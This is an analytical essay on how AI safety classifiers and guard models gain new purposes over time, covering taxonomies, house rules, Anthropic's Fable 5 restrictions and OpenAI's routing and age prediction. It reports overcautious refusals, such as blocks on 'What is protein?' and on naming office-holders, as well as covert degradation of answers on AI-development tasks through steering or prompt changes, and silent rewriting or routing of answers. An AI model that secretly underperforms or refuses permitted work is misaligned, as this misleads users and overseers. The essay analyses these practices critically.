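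Much of this growth began outside Meta. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, thirteen of the fourteen categories follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Meta adopted it because guard models built on different policies are hard to compare, and it hoped other companies would do the same. That is a reasonable motive, and Meta published the list. But a developer who installed the first version to block help with weapons and later upgraded would also have started screening for defamation and incorrect information about elections, unless they edited the default categories.

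Meta warns that judging defamation, intellectual property and elections may require current factual knowledge, and it recommends more complex systems for products where these categories matter a lot. A classifier can often recognise bomb-making instructions from the text alone, but it cannot tell that way whether an accusation is false or whether a publisher has licensed a passage. The three categories, which were added after the first version, therefore require the same software to make a different kind of judgement.

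OpenAI's free moderation service for developers also grew, but it stayed closer to its original subjects. It began in August 2022 with seven categories covering hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Inan and colleagues counted eleven by December 2023, after OpenAI had added harassment and separate self-harm categories for stating an intention and for giving instructions. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a classifier with two more categories, "illicit" and "illicit/violent", which cover advice on breaking the law.

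OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen categories, according to *OpenAI Moderation*, a documentation page from the software company Mozilla.ai. None covers copyright, defamation or elections. OpenAI offers a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse, but only to approved organisations. OpenAI runs more than the moderation service on its own products, so the service is weak evidence about ChatGPT. It is still a good example of a taxonomy that nearly doubled in length without adding brand rules or copyright claims.

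### Whom one taxonomy protects

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for Llama Guard 4 defines the categories but does not specify whom each one protects. The sorting below is therefore a judgement based on the definitions, and several categories could go in more than one row.

| Mainly protects | Categories | Who else may benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Self-harm; specialised advice | The provider, which avoids liability for bad advice |
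| Particular people or groups | Child exploitation; sex crimes; hate; defamation; privacy; intellectual property | The provider, which avoids lawsuits over defamation and copyright |
| The public | Violent crimes; non-violent crimes; indiscriminate weapons; elections | Individual victims of crime |
| The provider | Code interpreter abuse; sexual content | Other customers on the same computers; young users |

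Specialised advice is the hardest category to place. Meta's definition covers any "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice", good or bad. Under a literal reading, even a correct explanation of a child's blood test would be unsafe. If the category existed only to protect users, blocking wrong or reckless advice and allowing the rest would make more sense. A ban on all of it fits the provider's interest in avoiding liability at least as well as it fits the aim of protecting users.

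Sexual content is in the provider's row because the definition covers erotic writing about consenting adults, which has no obvious victim. A company may not want its product to write erotica, and it has the right to make that choice. The code interpreter abuse category protects the computers that run the model. Filters that stop competitors from copying a model would belong in the same row, although Llama Guard has no such category.

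Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and the codes of any violated categories on the second. A violation of any of the fourteen categories produces the same "unsafe" verdict, so an application that reads only the first line will treat an erotic story and a recipe for nerve gas alike.

### Policies that the model reads

Llama Guard was already partway to the second route, because its category list is part of every input. Inan and colleagues trained it to follow the list by randomly deleting categories from the training examples. They changed an example's label to "safe" when they deleted the category it violated. The model learned to judge a text only against the categories in its input, and a developer could write new ones without retraining it.

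This flexibility had limits. In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, a user complained about poor results, and one of the model's developers replied that it might not work well with categories very different from ordinary content moderation and suggested further training. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also classes Llama Guard's taxonomy as fixed, since structural changes to it require retraining.

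Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, set out to build a guard model for any rule a business might write. The team, from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies. The starting topics included medical privacy law and age appropriateness, but also "Brand Consistency" and "Sales Conversion". The resulting rules include "Use the phrase 'leader in innovation' when discussing our company" and "Mention the 2024 JD Power awards if a customer brings up reliability".

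A safety filter usually flags an answer for something in it, as a weapons classifier does, but a praise rule flags an answer for leaving something out. Half of DynaGuard's training examples came from older safety datasets, which the team converted into rules such as "Do not print harmful content". The finished model returns the same verdict, a violation, for hate speech and for an answer that fails to mention an award.

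The largest DynaGuard model scored 73.1% on F1 on the team's own test policies, while Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1%. F1 combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. DynaGuard also averaged 81.1% across six ordinary safety benchmarks, compared with 72.1% for Llama Guard 3. In a smaller version of DynaGuard, however, replacing half the safety examples with house rules slightly lowered the score on one of those benchmarks.

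DynaGuard can also explain a violation so that the chatbot can correct its answer. In one demonstration, a rule allowed words such as "detailed" and "accurate" only if the user had mentioned OpenAI. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, used both words to describe itself. DynaGuard flagged the answer and explained why, and GPT-4.1-mini rewrote it without those words. A business could run this loop before showing the user an answer. The user would then see only the version that follows the company's rules, with no refusal or notice of the change.

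OpenAI released a similar tool, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. A developer supplies a policy along with the text to check, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before classifying the text. OpenAI's examples included a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to catch fake reviews. The company said that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples could still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every item takes time and computing power.

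*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, goes further in training a model to accept policy changes. It describes three kinds of change: adding a category, widening one and narrowing one. To produce training examples, a larger model took a text with a known verdict and wrote a new rule that either reversed the verdict or left it unchanged. For a harmless text, it might write a rule banning that sort of content. The guard model then had to learn from the rule, because the text alone no longer determined the right answer.

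Alibaba tested YuFeng-XGuard on new rules for an online shop, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property. It achieved an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models. When a second test widened or narrowed existing categories, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.67, and about a third of YuFeng-XGuard's flags were wrong. In Alibaba's tests, both models handled new rules better than changes to existing categories, which weakens the case for using text policies mainly to make filters more precise.

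*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model for text and images from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. The researchers tested it on cases where a new rule banned content that the default policy allowed. SingGuard reached the right verdict in 57% of these cases when it checked the rules one by one, compared with 38% for a general-purpose model of similar size. The rule-by-rule check took about seven seconds per item, while SingGuard's fast mode took less than half a second. Adding a new purpose may take only a paragraph of text, but the guard model will enforce it slowly or miss many violations.

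House rules can also remove safety rules. A policy supplied by an operator replaces SingGuard's default policy, and the model is instructed to label anything the new policy doesn't cover as safe. An operator who supplied only a ban on discussing competitors would therefore switch off the weapons category, perhaps without realising it. Operators can guard against this by including the default categories along with the new rule.

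In such a system, "unsafe" means little more than "against the current rules". Piao and colleagues showed this by labelling one set of images under five policies. The share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which banned pictures of a kiss.

### Political categories

Some makers of guard models have put politics into the default taxonomy. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, by Alibaba's Qwen team (2025), lists "Politically Sensitive Topics" beside violence and self-harm. The name is broader than the definition, which covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. The falsehoods must be "demonstrably untrue" and carry a risk of "public deception or social harm". A classifier that followed this definition closely would allow harsh but accurate criticism of a government.

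SingGuard's political category has no such general requirement. The default policy describes it as "Content involving political advocacy, rumors, unrest, historical distortion, or attacks on political figures". A more detailed taxonomy divides it into five parts:

- **Political rumours:** fabricated or distorted claims about institutions, policies, elections and similar subjects.
- **Subversive advocacy:** arguments or plans for "fundamentally changing or overthrowing an existing political system".
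- **Division and unrest:** incitement to political hatred or disorder, with protests in the same list as riots.
- **Sensitive history:** "nihilistic, distorted, or inflammatory" accounts of major events.
- **Attacks on political figures:** insults, defamation and threats, but also "malicious caricature".

Under this wording, a peaceful argument for abolishing a monarchy could be classed as unsafe, as could a cruel cartoon of a president. The detailed taxonomy covers only subversive advocacy, but the shorter default policy that the model reads covers political advocacy in general, which could include a leaflet for an ordinary candidate. Llama Guard's elections category is much narrower. It covers only factual errors about electoral systems and processes, such as when and where to vote. Those errors can prevent people from voting, whereas a caricature mainly hurts the politician.

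Chinese law probably explains much of the difference. Rules in force since August 2023 forbid public generative AI services from producing content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity, so companies offering chatbots in China need a way to comply. But developers anywhere can download Qwen3Guard, and Ant Group has also released SingGuard's code. A developer who keeps the default settings will enforce a political policy even in a country where no law requires it.

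Qwen3Guard has a third verdict between "safe" and "unsafe", called "controversial", which operators can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Which mode scores better depends on the test data. On ToxicChat, a public set of labelled chatbot prompts, the largest model's F1 score was 82.8% in loose mode and 68.9% in strict mode. On Aegis, another public set, it was 76.0% in loose mode and 91.4% in strict mode. The people who labelled the two sets evidently used different standards for what counts as harmful.

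### One control panel

Large cloud companies sell these functions together. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety scores text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It can also look for song lyrics and other copyrighted text, apply a customer's own word lists and categories, and check whether an answer agrees with its source documents. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails combines harm filters with "denied topics", which a customer describes in a sentence or two, and with word lists, personal-data filters and a similar check on answers. In its documentation, Amazon suggests competitors' names as one use for the word list.

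Businesses often have good reasons for such rules. Hoover and colleagues cite Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held responsible after the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund. None of Llama Guard's fourteen categories would have caught that mistake. A rule against promising refunds outside the airline's policy might have, which would have protected both the customer and the airline. Banks may not want a general chatbot to recommend investments, and a shop's chatbot doesn't need to discuss religion. Users can see that they are dealing with a shop and can ask other questions elsewhere.

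Flexible rules can also make a filter less restrictive. Hoover and colleagues give the example of a medical service that wants to block sexual content but needs its chatbot to discuss anatomy. With a fixed classifier, the service has to accept wrong blocks, go without a filter, or pay for retraining. It can instead write an exemption if it uses a guard model that takes a written policy as input.

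Cost is the other argument for a combined tool. A company that buys separate products to check for violence, personal data, copyrighted text, forbidden topics and invented facts has to test and maintain all five, and each could delay every answer. One service with five settings is cheaper and easier to keep up to date. Without it, a small firm might skip some of the checks, including those for serious harm.

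A business can use these tools without presenting its own preferences as safety, and one that openly adopts a house rule for its own product is not engaged in function creep as Koops defines it. But products that combine house rules with safety filters make it easy to blur the difference. A Bedrock customer writes one message for all blocked requests and another for all blocked answers, so a user who names a competitor can get the same notice as one who asks how to build a bomb.

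## Filters that protect the provider

The house rules described so far come from businesses that build products on someone else's model. Companies that develop models also run filters to protect themselves from competitors, lawsuits or bad publicity. The purpose of such a filter is hardest to determine when the filter may also prevent a public danger, as Anthropic argues about two of the limits it placed on Claude Fable 5.

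### The launch of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners that defend critical software, while Fable 5 went to the public with extra classifiers around it. Anthropic's launch post listed three subjects for these classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and users could see the switch.

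Like the biology filter, the cybersecurity classifiers were broad on purpose. They covered offensive work in general because the model could carry out several stages of an attack by itself. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. She expected wrong fallbacks to become rarer. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that when the company narrowed the biology filter that August, it kept blocking virology and toxicology.

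Early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions, but the rate varied widely between kinds of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, includes results from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks that a model completes by typing commands. In 20.9% of its attempts, Fable 5 hit a safety block and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3% overall, and Mythos 5 scored 88%. Anthropic reported no separate Fable 5 score on another test, in which a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of task.

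Some of the blocks had no plausible connection to an attack. The day after the launch, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8. The same question produced a normal answer a day later, according to the newsletter's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

### The limits that users could not see

The system card also disclosed a fourth limit, which was missing from the launch post's list. It applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, meaning the most capable ones. Anthropic revised this part of the card two days later, but the original wording survives in quotations. The software developer Simon Willison, in a blog post of 10 June, quoted a long excerpt from what he described as a 319-page document. In Willison (2026), the excerpt gives three examples of affected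 work:

- **Pretraining pipelines:** the software that prepares text and feeds it to a model during the first and longest stage of training.
- **Distributed training infrastructure:** the systems that spread training over thousands of chips.
- **Accelerator design:** the design of the chips themselves.

Anthropic had Fable 5 answer flagged requests of this kind rather than sending them to another model, but weakened the answers without notifying the user. The original passage, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, named three possible methods. The first, prompt modification, changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction the user never wrote.

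The second method uses steering vectors, which change the model's internal activations as it processes a request, whereas the linear probe described earlier only reads them. Steering replaces the activations h with h + αv, where v is a direction associated with some behaviour and α sets the strength of the change. The third method, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, trains a small set of additional weights that alter the model's behaviour. Any of the three methods could make Fable 5 worse at designing a training pipeline without changing the tone of its answers.

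Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The weapons filter of Cunningham and colleagues flagged a slightly larger share of traffic. A small share of organisations can still be a large part of one profession. If 300,000 organisations used the model, 0.1% would be 300, which could include university laboratories and start-ups as well as the few companies that train frontier models.

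Hiding the limit made it harder to evade, because a user who sees a notice can reword the request until the notice disappears, and a rival laboratory would have the skill and motive to do so. But a researcher whom the classifier flagged by mistake also got no notice. If the researcher's training code then ran slowly, the researcher couldn't tell whether Fable 5 had made an ordinary error or Anthropic had weakened the answer. With a visible fallback, the researcher could at least have switched to another company's model.

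The hidden limits also resembled one of the risk pathways that Anthropic assesses in the same card, in which a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) undermines research at other well-resourced AI developers. The important differences are that Anthropic chose the limits itself, disclosed them and meant them to withhold ability rather than plant faults. But to the affected developer, both would look like an assistant that covertly does worse work than it could.

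### Two days of objections

Many of the critics accepted Fable 5's other filters. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, found the cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but thought Anthropic was within its rights and "intellectually consistent" in using them. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he attributed the damage to the AI-development limits. Understanding AI reported that he also called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned".

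Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, called the undisclosed weakening "shockingly hostile". The technology blogger Robert Scoble said he had never seen the AI community so angry about a major release. Both remarks appear in *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch. Fortune (2026) traced the objection to a basic expectation that a tool will either do what users ask or tell them that it won't.

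Anthropic changed course late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch. In a statement to WIRED, quoted by Willison, it said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised "for not getting the balance right". It announced on its developer account that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week. Dent (2026) remarked in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that the episode looked bad for a company that prides itself on working closely with academics.

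The changelog in the revised system card, dated 11 June, records the replacement. The new description no longer includes the traffic estimate or the three methods. A section on the model's welfare still includes some of the history. Early prototypes of the hidden limits had caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, which Anthropic treated as apparent distress. With the version Anthropic launched, the model showed no more signs of distress than it did without the limits.

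The company stopped concealing the restriction but kept it. Willison welcomed the change but said it would be much better to drop the whole category of refusals. An apology for poor disclosure could not settle that disagreement, which is about the filter's purpose.

### A safety measure or a competitive barrier

To distil a model, a developer collects its answers to many prompts and trains another model to reproduce them. The copy can acquire much of the original's ability but none of its classifiers, which are separate software around the original. Anthropic argues that distilling Fable 5 is therefore a safety risk, because it could spread near-frontier abilities to models that people release without proper safeguards. It said it had already identified large-scale attempts to copy Claude to train competing models in authoritarian countries.

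This argument is stronger for general ability than for knowledge about weapons. Even after the August narrowing, Fable 5's filter blocked virology and toxicology, so somebody copying the public model would collect few of its best answers on pathogens, but they could copy its skill at coding and long chains of reasoning. That skill might later help with harmful work and would also help them sell a cheaper competitor to Claude, so a classifier that prevents the copying serves both the public and Anthropic's revenue.

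In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, a critic writing as mkotlikov stresses the revenue and points out that Anthropic's terms already banned distillation and the use of Claude to build competing products. The critic also accuses the company of hypocrisy for training its own models on the open internet and then treating people who learned from its outputs as thieves. That charge is about fairness and doesn't affect whether an unprotected copy would be dangerous.

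Anthropic justifies the AI-development limits by citing both a public danger and a commercial rule. Its system card says that AI can speed up AI research, and that the company fears helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it is uncertain how severe this danger is. It also notes that its terms already prohibit using Claude to develop competing models, and argues that a classifier avoids helping the people most willing to break those terms.

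Other findings in the card made the danger look modest in June. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and it had not observed AI doubling the pace of its progress over a sustained period. A model can fall well short of both marks and still give a competitor useful help, but these findings made it harder to argue that the limits were urgent.

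By November the evidence for acceleration was stronger. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, uses this estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that its newest model still fell outside its category for automated research. The estimate supports both readings of the limits, because if the model nearly doubles the speed of AI research, rivals with weak safeguards could become dangerous sooner, and withholding the model from them also has great commercial value.

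Critics who call the limits a competitive barrier don't need to show that the safety argument is insincere. *Behold Mythos!* objects to the restriction even when users receive a notice. It compares the restriction to hypothetical cases in which Microsoft forbids developers to use Windows to write competing software, or Google refuses to show search results about founding a rival company. The comparison shows why it is troubling for a widely used tool to exclude its maker's competitors. It answers the safety argument less well, because Windows does not do a growing share of the work of designing its successor.

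### What would tell the two readings apart

Anthropic's published description offers some evidence for the safety reading. The classifiers target the construction of frontier models, and the company expects them not to affect most AI development and research. A filter designed purely for commercial reasons might also block help with a small customer-service model or a rival coding assistant, since these products could take Anthropic's customers without advancing the frontier. If outside testers found such blocks regularly, and more often than ordinary classifier errors would explain, the safety reading would become much less credible.

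The main weakness of that reading is that the filter sorts requests by subject, while Anthropic says it is worried about developers with inadequate safeguards. A careful laboratory that asks for help with a pretraining pipeline gets the same fallback as a reckless one. Exempting developers who meet a published safety standard would fit the stated reason better. Refusing to offer that exemption would suggest a competitive motive, although Anthropic could reply that it cannot inspect another company's safeguards well enough to rely on them.

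Exemptions exist for the other subjects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's recently expanded verification programmes. Mowshowitz likewise describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with more permissive safeguards, primarily in those fields. Neither programme is for people who build language models, and it is unclear from these descriptions whether the distillation and AI-development classifiers still run on Fable 5.2.

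The lack of an equivalent vetting programme for AI research would be weak evidence of a commercial motive. Vetting works in biology because the danger depends heavily on who is asking. A provider can let a legitimate vaccine researcher use the model without giving a terrorist the same help. But if the danger is that the whole field of AI moves too fast, even a well-meaning researcher adds to it by publishing a better training method.

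For the same reason, how the classifier treats academics would be informative mainly in the details. If a university group wants to train a small model to study how deception develops, both readings predict that it should get help, because the work threatens neither Anthropic's sales nor the pace of frontier research. If the group wants to publish a faster way to train very large models, both predict a block. More useful cases lie between these, such as a safety project that needs frontier-scale training code but would publish only its findings about risk, or a commercial product whose training methods are years old. Figures on how often the classifier flags each kind of user would therefore be more useful than the total share of traffic it flags.

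Anthropic's own conduct is the most direct test. Its staff used Mythos 5 extensively before the release, and the system card's examples include investigating how to steer the model and working on tools to test it. If AI-driven AI research were dangerous regardless of who did it, the company would have reason to restrict itself too. But its claim concerns only developers whose safeguards do not match their models. Internal use is consistent with that claim only if Anthropic's safeguards are better than those of the companies it blocks. Independent comparisons would be more convincing evidence of this than the company's own assessment.

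Another test is whether business partners get exemptions. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and both design AI chips, one of the subjects the classifier covers. If their engineers could get an exemption that was unavailable to unrelated chip designers with equally good safeguards, the difference would be hard to explain on safety grounds.

The system card describes the safeguards in two ways. Its main description refers to safeguards for "frontier LLM development", but the welfare section's heading calls the original version "competitive use safeguards". The heading may be internal shorthand for a rule in the terms of service, so it proves little about motive, but it suggests that people inside the company also thought of the limits in terms of competition.

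The available evidence best fits a mixture of purposes. The subjects Anthropic lists fit its account of the danger, but the restriction exempts Anthropic itself and covers competitors no matter how careful they are. The limits gave Fable 5's filters a purpose that the launch post had not mentioned, which makes them a plausible case of function creep in June. The visible fallback and the revised card made the change public, so people could argue about it.

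### Copyright filters as a condition of indemnity

Filters for copyrighted text protect a provider more openly, because their commercial purpose is written into contracts. In September 2023 Microsoft offered business customers an indemnity, a promise to defend them if copyright owners sued them over the output of its Copilot assistants and to pay any resulting judgment or settlement. That November, Microsoft extended the indemnity to developers who build products with OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service. Both groups had to use the filters and other protections Microsoft required to be covered.

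Microsoft published a list of these conditions for Azure developers. An application that generates text must run the protected-material filter in blocking mode. This filter compares the model's answers with known song lyrics, news articles, recipes and other web text. A second filter checks generated code against public code on GitHub. Developers can label matching code instead of blocking it, but they must then follow the licence the filter identifies.

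The conditions go beyond copyright filters. The developer has to instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test the product for copied output and keep the results in case of a claim. The developer must also switch on the filter against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. That filter can stop a user from extracting instructions for an attack, and here it also helps preserve a company's legal protection. It can serve this second purpose without any change to its categories or threshold.

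Like a fire insurer that requires sprinklers, Microsoft wants customers to reduce the risk because it pays if they lose in court. Authors and musicians also benefit, because the filter makes it harder to get free copies of their work from a chatbot. OpenAI and Google set similar conditions on their own indemnities, which exclude customers who disable or ignore the filters provided.

This arrangement has little of the "creep" in Koops's definition. Microsoft labels protected material separately from violence or self-harm and states what a developer loses by turning the filter off. But the filter can block legitimate quotations. Suppose a school publisher builds a poetry tutor and has paid for the right to reproduce the poems. A filter that only matches text has no record of that right and may block the poems anyway. The publisher then has to give up either the quotations or the indemnity.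 Students who use the tutor have no say in that choice and may not know why a verse is missing.

Copyright owners can also turn an existing filter into a legal obligation. In October 2023 a group of music publishers, including Universal and Concord, sued Anthropic over song lyrics in its training data and Claude's answers. In January 2025 a federal judge in California approved an agreement on part of the dispute. Under it, Anthropic had to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics, apply them to new models, and investigate any failures the publishers reported. As with Cleanfeed, the obligation applied to an existing system, but the guardrails' purpose did not change because Anthropic was already using them for copyright.

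### Elections, politicians and private names

Restrictions on political answers are harder to classify, because a wrong answer can both harm voters and embarrass the provider. In December 2023 Google announced that it would limit the election questions its chatbot Bard would answer before the 2024 elections. By March 2024 it was applying the limits to Bard's successor, Gemini, in India and other countries with elections that year. People who asked about candidates or parties got a message recommending Google Search.

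Google said it was acting out of caution. The danger was real, because chatbots often made factual mistakes and a false polling date could keep someone from voting. The company also had its own reasons to avoid politics. In February 2024, an Indian minister had said that Gemini's answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist broke Indian law. That month, Google had also suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after users found historically inaccurate ones.

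The restriction was broader than the danger to voters required. In March 2025, four months after the American election, the news site TechCrunch found that Gemini sometimes refused to name the sitting president and vice-president, while rival chatbots answered similar questions. Google corrected some of the answers after the site contacted it, but Gemini remained inconsistent. Refusing to name an office-holder can protect Google from complaints about politically sensitive answers, and does not keep anyone from missing a vote. Part of the problem, though, may have been an imprecise filter that nobody had updated.

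Google has replaced the model behind Gemini several times since then, so the 2025 test does not show what the chatbot refuses at the end of 2026. A useful new test would compare questions about voting procedures with questions about politicians, in countries with and without an approaching election. If Gemini still refused questions about politicians long after a vote, protecting voters would be a poor explanation for the refusals.

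OpenAI's blocks on personal names were narrower but cruder. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would stop mid-answer and display an error when it reached the name "David Mayer". They soon found other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. The blocks affected ChatGPT, but developers who called OpenAI's models directly could still get the names.

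Some of these people had good reason to object to what ChatGPT had written about them. Hood, an Australian mayor, had exposed a bribery scandal, but the chatbot falsely described him as one of the offenders. In 2023, he threatened to sue for defamation. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley, an American law professor. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed that block. It did not give a comparable explanation for the other names.

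Blocking a person's name may protect them from a damaging falsehood and the provider from a lawsuit. But the filter matches a string of letters, so it also removes accurate statements about that person and everyone who shares the name. It could even interfere with unrelated tasks. Researchers pointed out that if someone put a blocked name in faint text on a web page or in an image, ChatGPT would break off when it tried to repeat the contents.

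## New uses for the flags

Most of the changes described so far altered what a filter blocks, but a company can also keep the same categories and use the flags in new ways. In mid-2025, a ChatGPT user who wrote about suicide would normally have got a sympathetic answer and a helpline number. By late 2026, OpenAI could also respond to the same message by switching the user to another model, alerting the parents if the user was a teenager, and keeping adverts out of the conversation.

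### Moving distressed users to another model

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) said that the company had already trained its models to refer suicidal users to helplines, and that its classifiers already blocked answers that went against this training. OpenAI also admitted that the training could weaken in long conversations, so a model that offered a helpline at first might give a harmful answer many messages later.

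ChatGPT already had a router, software that sends a request either to a fast chat model or to a slower "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering. In early September, OpenAI extended the router's use to safety. The news report *OpenAI to route sensitive conversations to GPT-5, introduce parental controls* quotes the company's plan to send some conversations to a reasoning model, for example "when our system detects signs of acute distress". The Wall Street Journal had just reported on Stein-Erik Soelberg, a man with a history of mental illness who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT validated his paranoid beliefs.

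Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching models in the middle of conversations without telling them. Some had deliberately chosen GPT-4o, an older model whose return many users had demanded when GPT-5 became the default in August. In a 28 September statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system for "sensitive and emotional topics". He said each switch applied to a single message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

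The Decoder pointed out that this went further than the earlier announcement about acute distress. Sadness over a dead pet fits Turley's description but not the original one. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the routing off, and one complained of "silent overrides" and a model menu that was "basically UI theater". BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reported that many experts and users supported the change, while others complained that OpenAI was treating adults like children. The company gave itself 120 days to improve the system.

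OpenAI had evidence that the switch could help people in a crisis, having found that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. For these users, routing serves the filter's original purpose of protecting the person writing, and it is less blunt than a refusal. But the figure doesn't show that someone who is merely sad benefits from a different model. OpenAI extended routing to milder cases on its own authority and explained this only after users noticed. A visible notice, like the one for Fable 5's fallback, would have addressed the complaint about secrecy but not the one about lack of choice.

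### Estimating who is under 18

OpenAI next applied automated detection to whole accounts. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI announced a plan to estimate users' ages and said it would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflicted. The rollout began in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals its classifier used: the account's age, the times of day the user was active, usage patterns and the user's stated age.

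If the classifier estimated that a user was under 18, ChatGPT limited material such as gore, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. OpenAI applied the same limits when it was unsure of a user's age. Adults could remove the limits by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the "general topics you talk about" to the signals used to estimate a user's age. What someone discusses can therefore affect the rules for their whole account as well as the answer to one message. The page doesn't specify how OpenAI identifies these topics, so it is unclear whether safety flags contribute to the estimate. Users moved to the teenage version get an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona may ask them for a selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. It deletes these within seven days and does not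 pass them to OpenAI.

The estimate can be wrong in both directions. The system classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million people. Adults were also placed in the teenage version, and some objected that correcting the mistake invaded their privacy, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. A stricter threshold would catch more minors, but more adults would have to show their faces or documents to an outside company.

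The best argument for estimating age is that children can lie about their birthdays. Without an estimate, OpenAI would have to choose between rules too loose for children and too strict for adults. It also had a commercial reason, because it planned to let adults use some previously restricted material, including erotica. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* called age verification a necessary first step towards this. OpenAI later postponed its "Adult Mode" indefinitely but kept the age estimates.

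In August 2026, the age estimates gained an educational use. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes homework reminders for accounts that the company believes belong to teenagers. When a user seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, ChatGPT can redirect them to Study Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of giving the answer. The age estimates were meant to protect children, as limits on gore and sexual role play do. Discouraging copied homework is a different purpose, although OpenAI announced it openly and many parents probably welcome it. An adult mistaken for a teenager could get the same reminders while preparing for an evening class.

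### When a flag leads to the police

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI also disclosed that it could pass users' conversations to the police. When its systems detected a user planning to hurt other people, a small team reviewed the conversation and could ban the account. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement". The company said it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. The disclosure came in the middle of a long post about mental health. Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism that people were furious.

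The exemption for self-harm soon narrowed. *Building Towards Age Prediction* (2025), a summary of the September plan for teenagers, says police may be involved in rare cases of distress among users under 18.

By then OpenAI had already banned a user in Canada without referring the account to the police, a decision that would test its rule. Its automated system had flagged the account for possible violence in June 2025. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police after the user had described gun violence over several days, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*. On 10 February 2026, a mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Police alleged that the user, by then 18, had killed eight people and injured about 25 before taking her own life, according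 to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that reviewers in June had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company's rule required for a referral. OpenAI had since made the rule more flexible, because someone can pose an imminent risk without telling a chatbot the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new rule.

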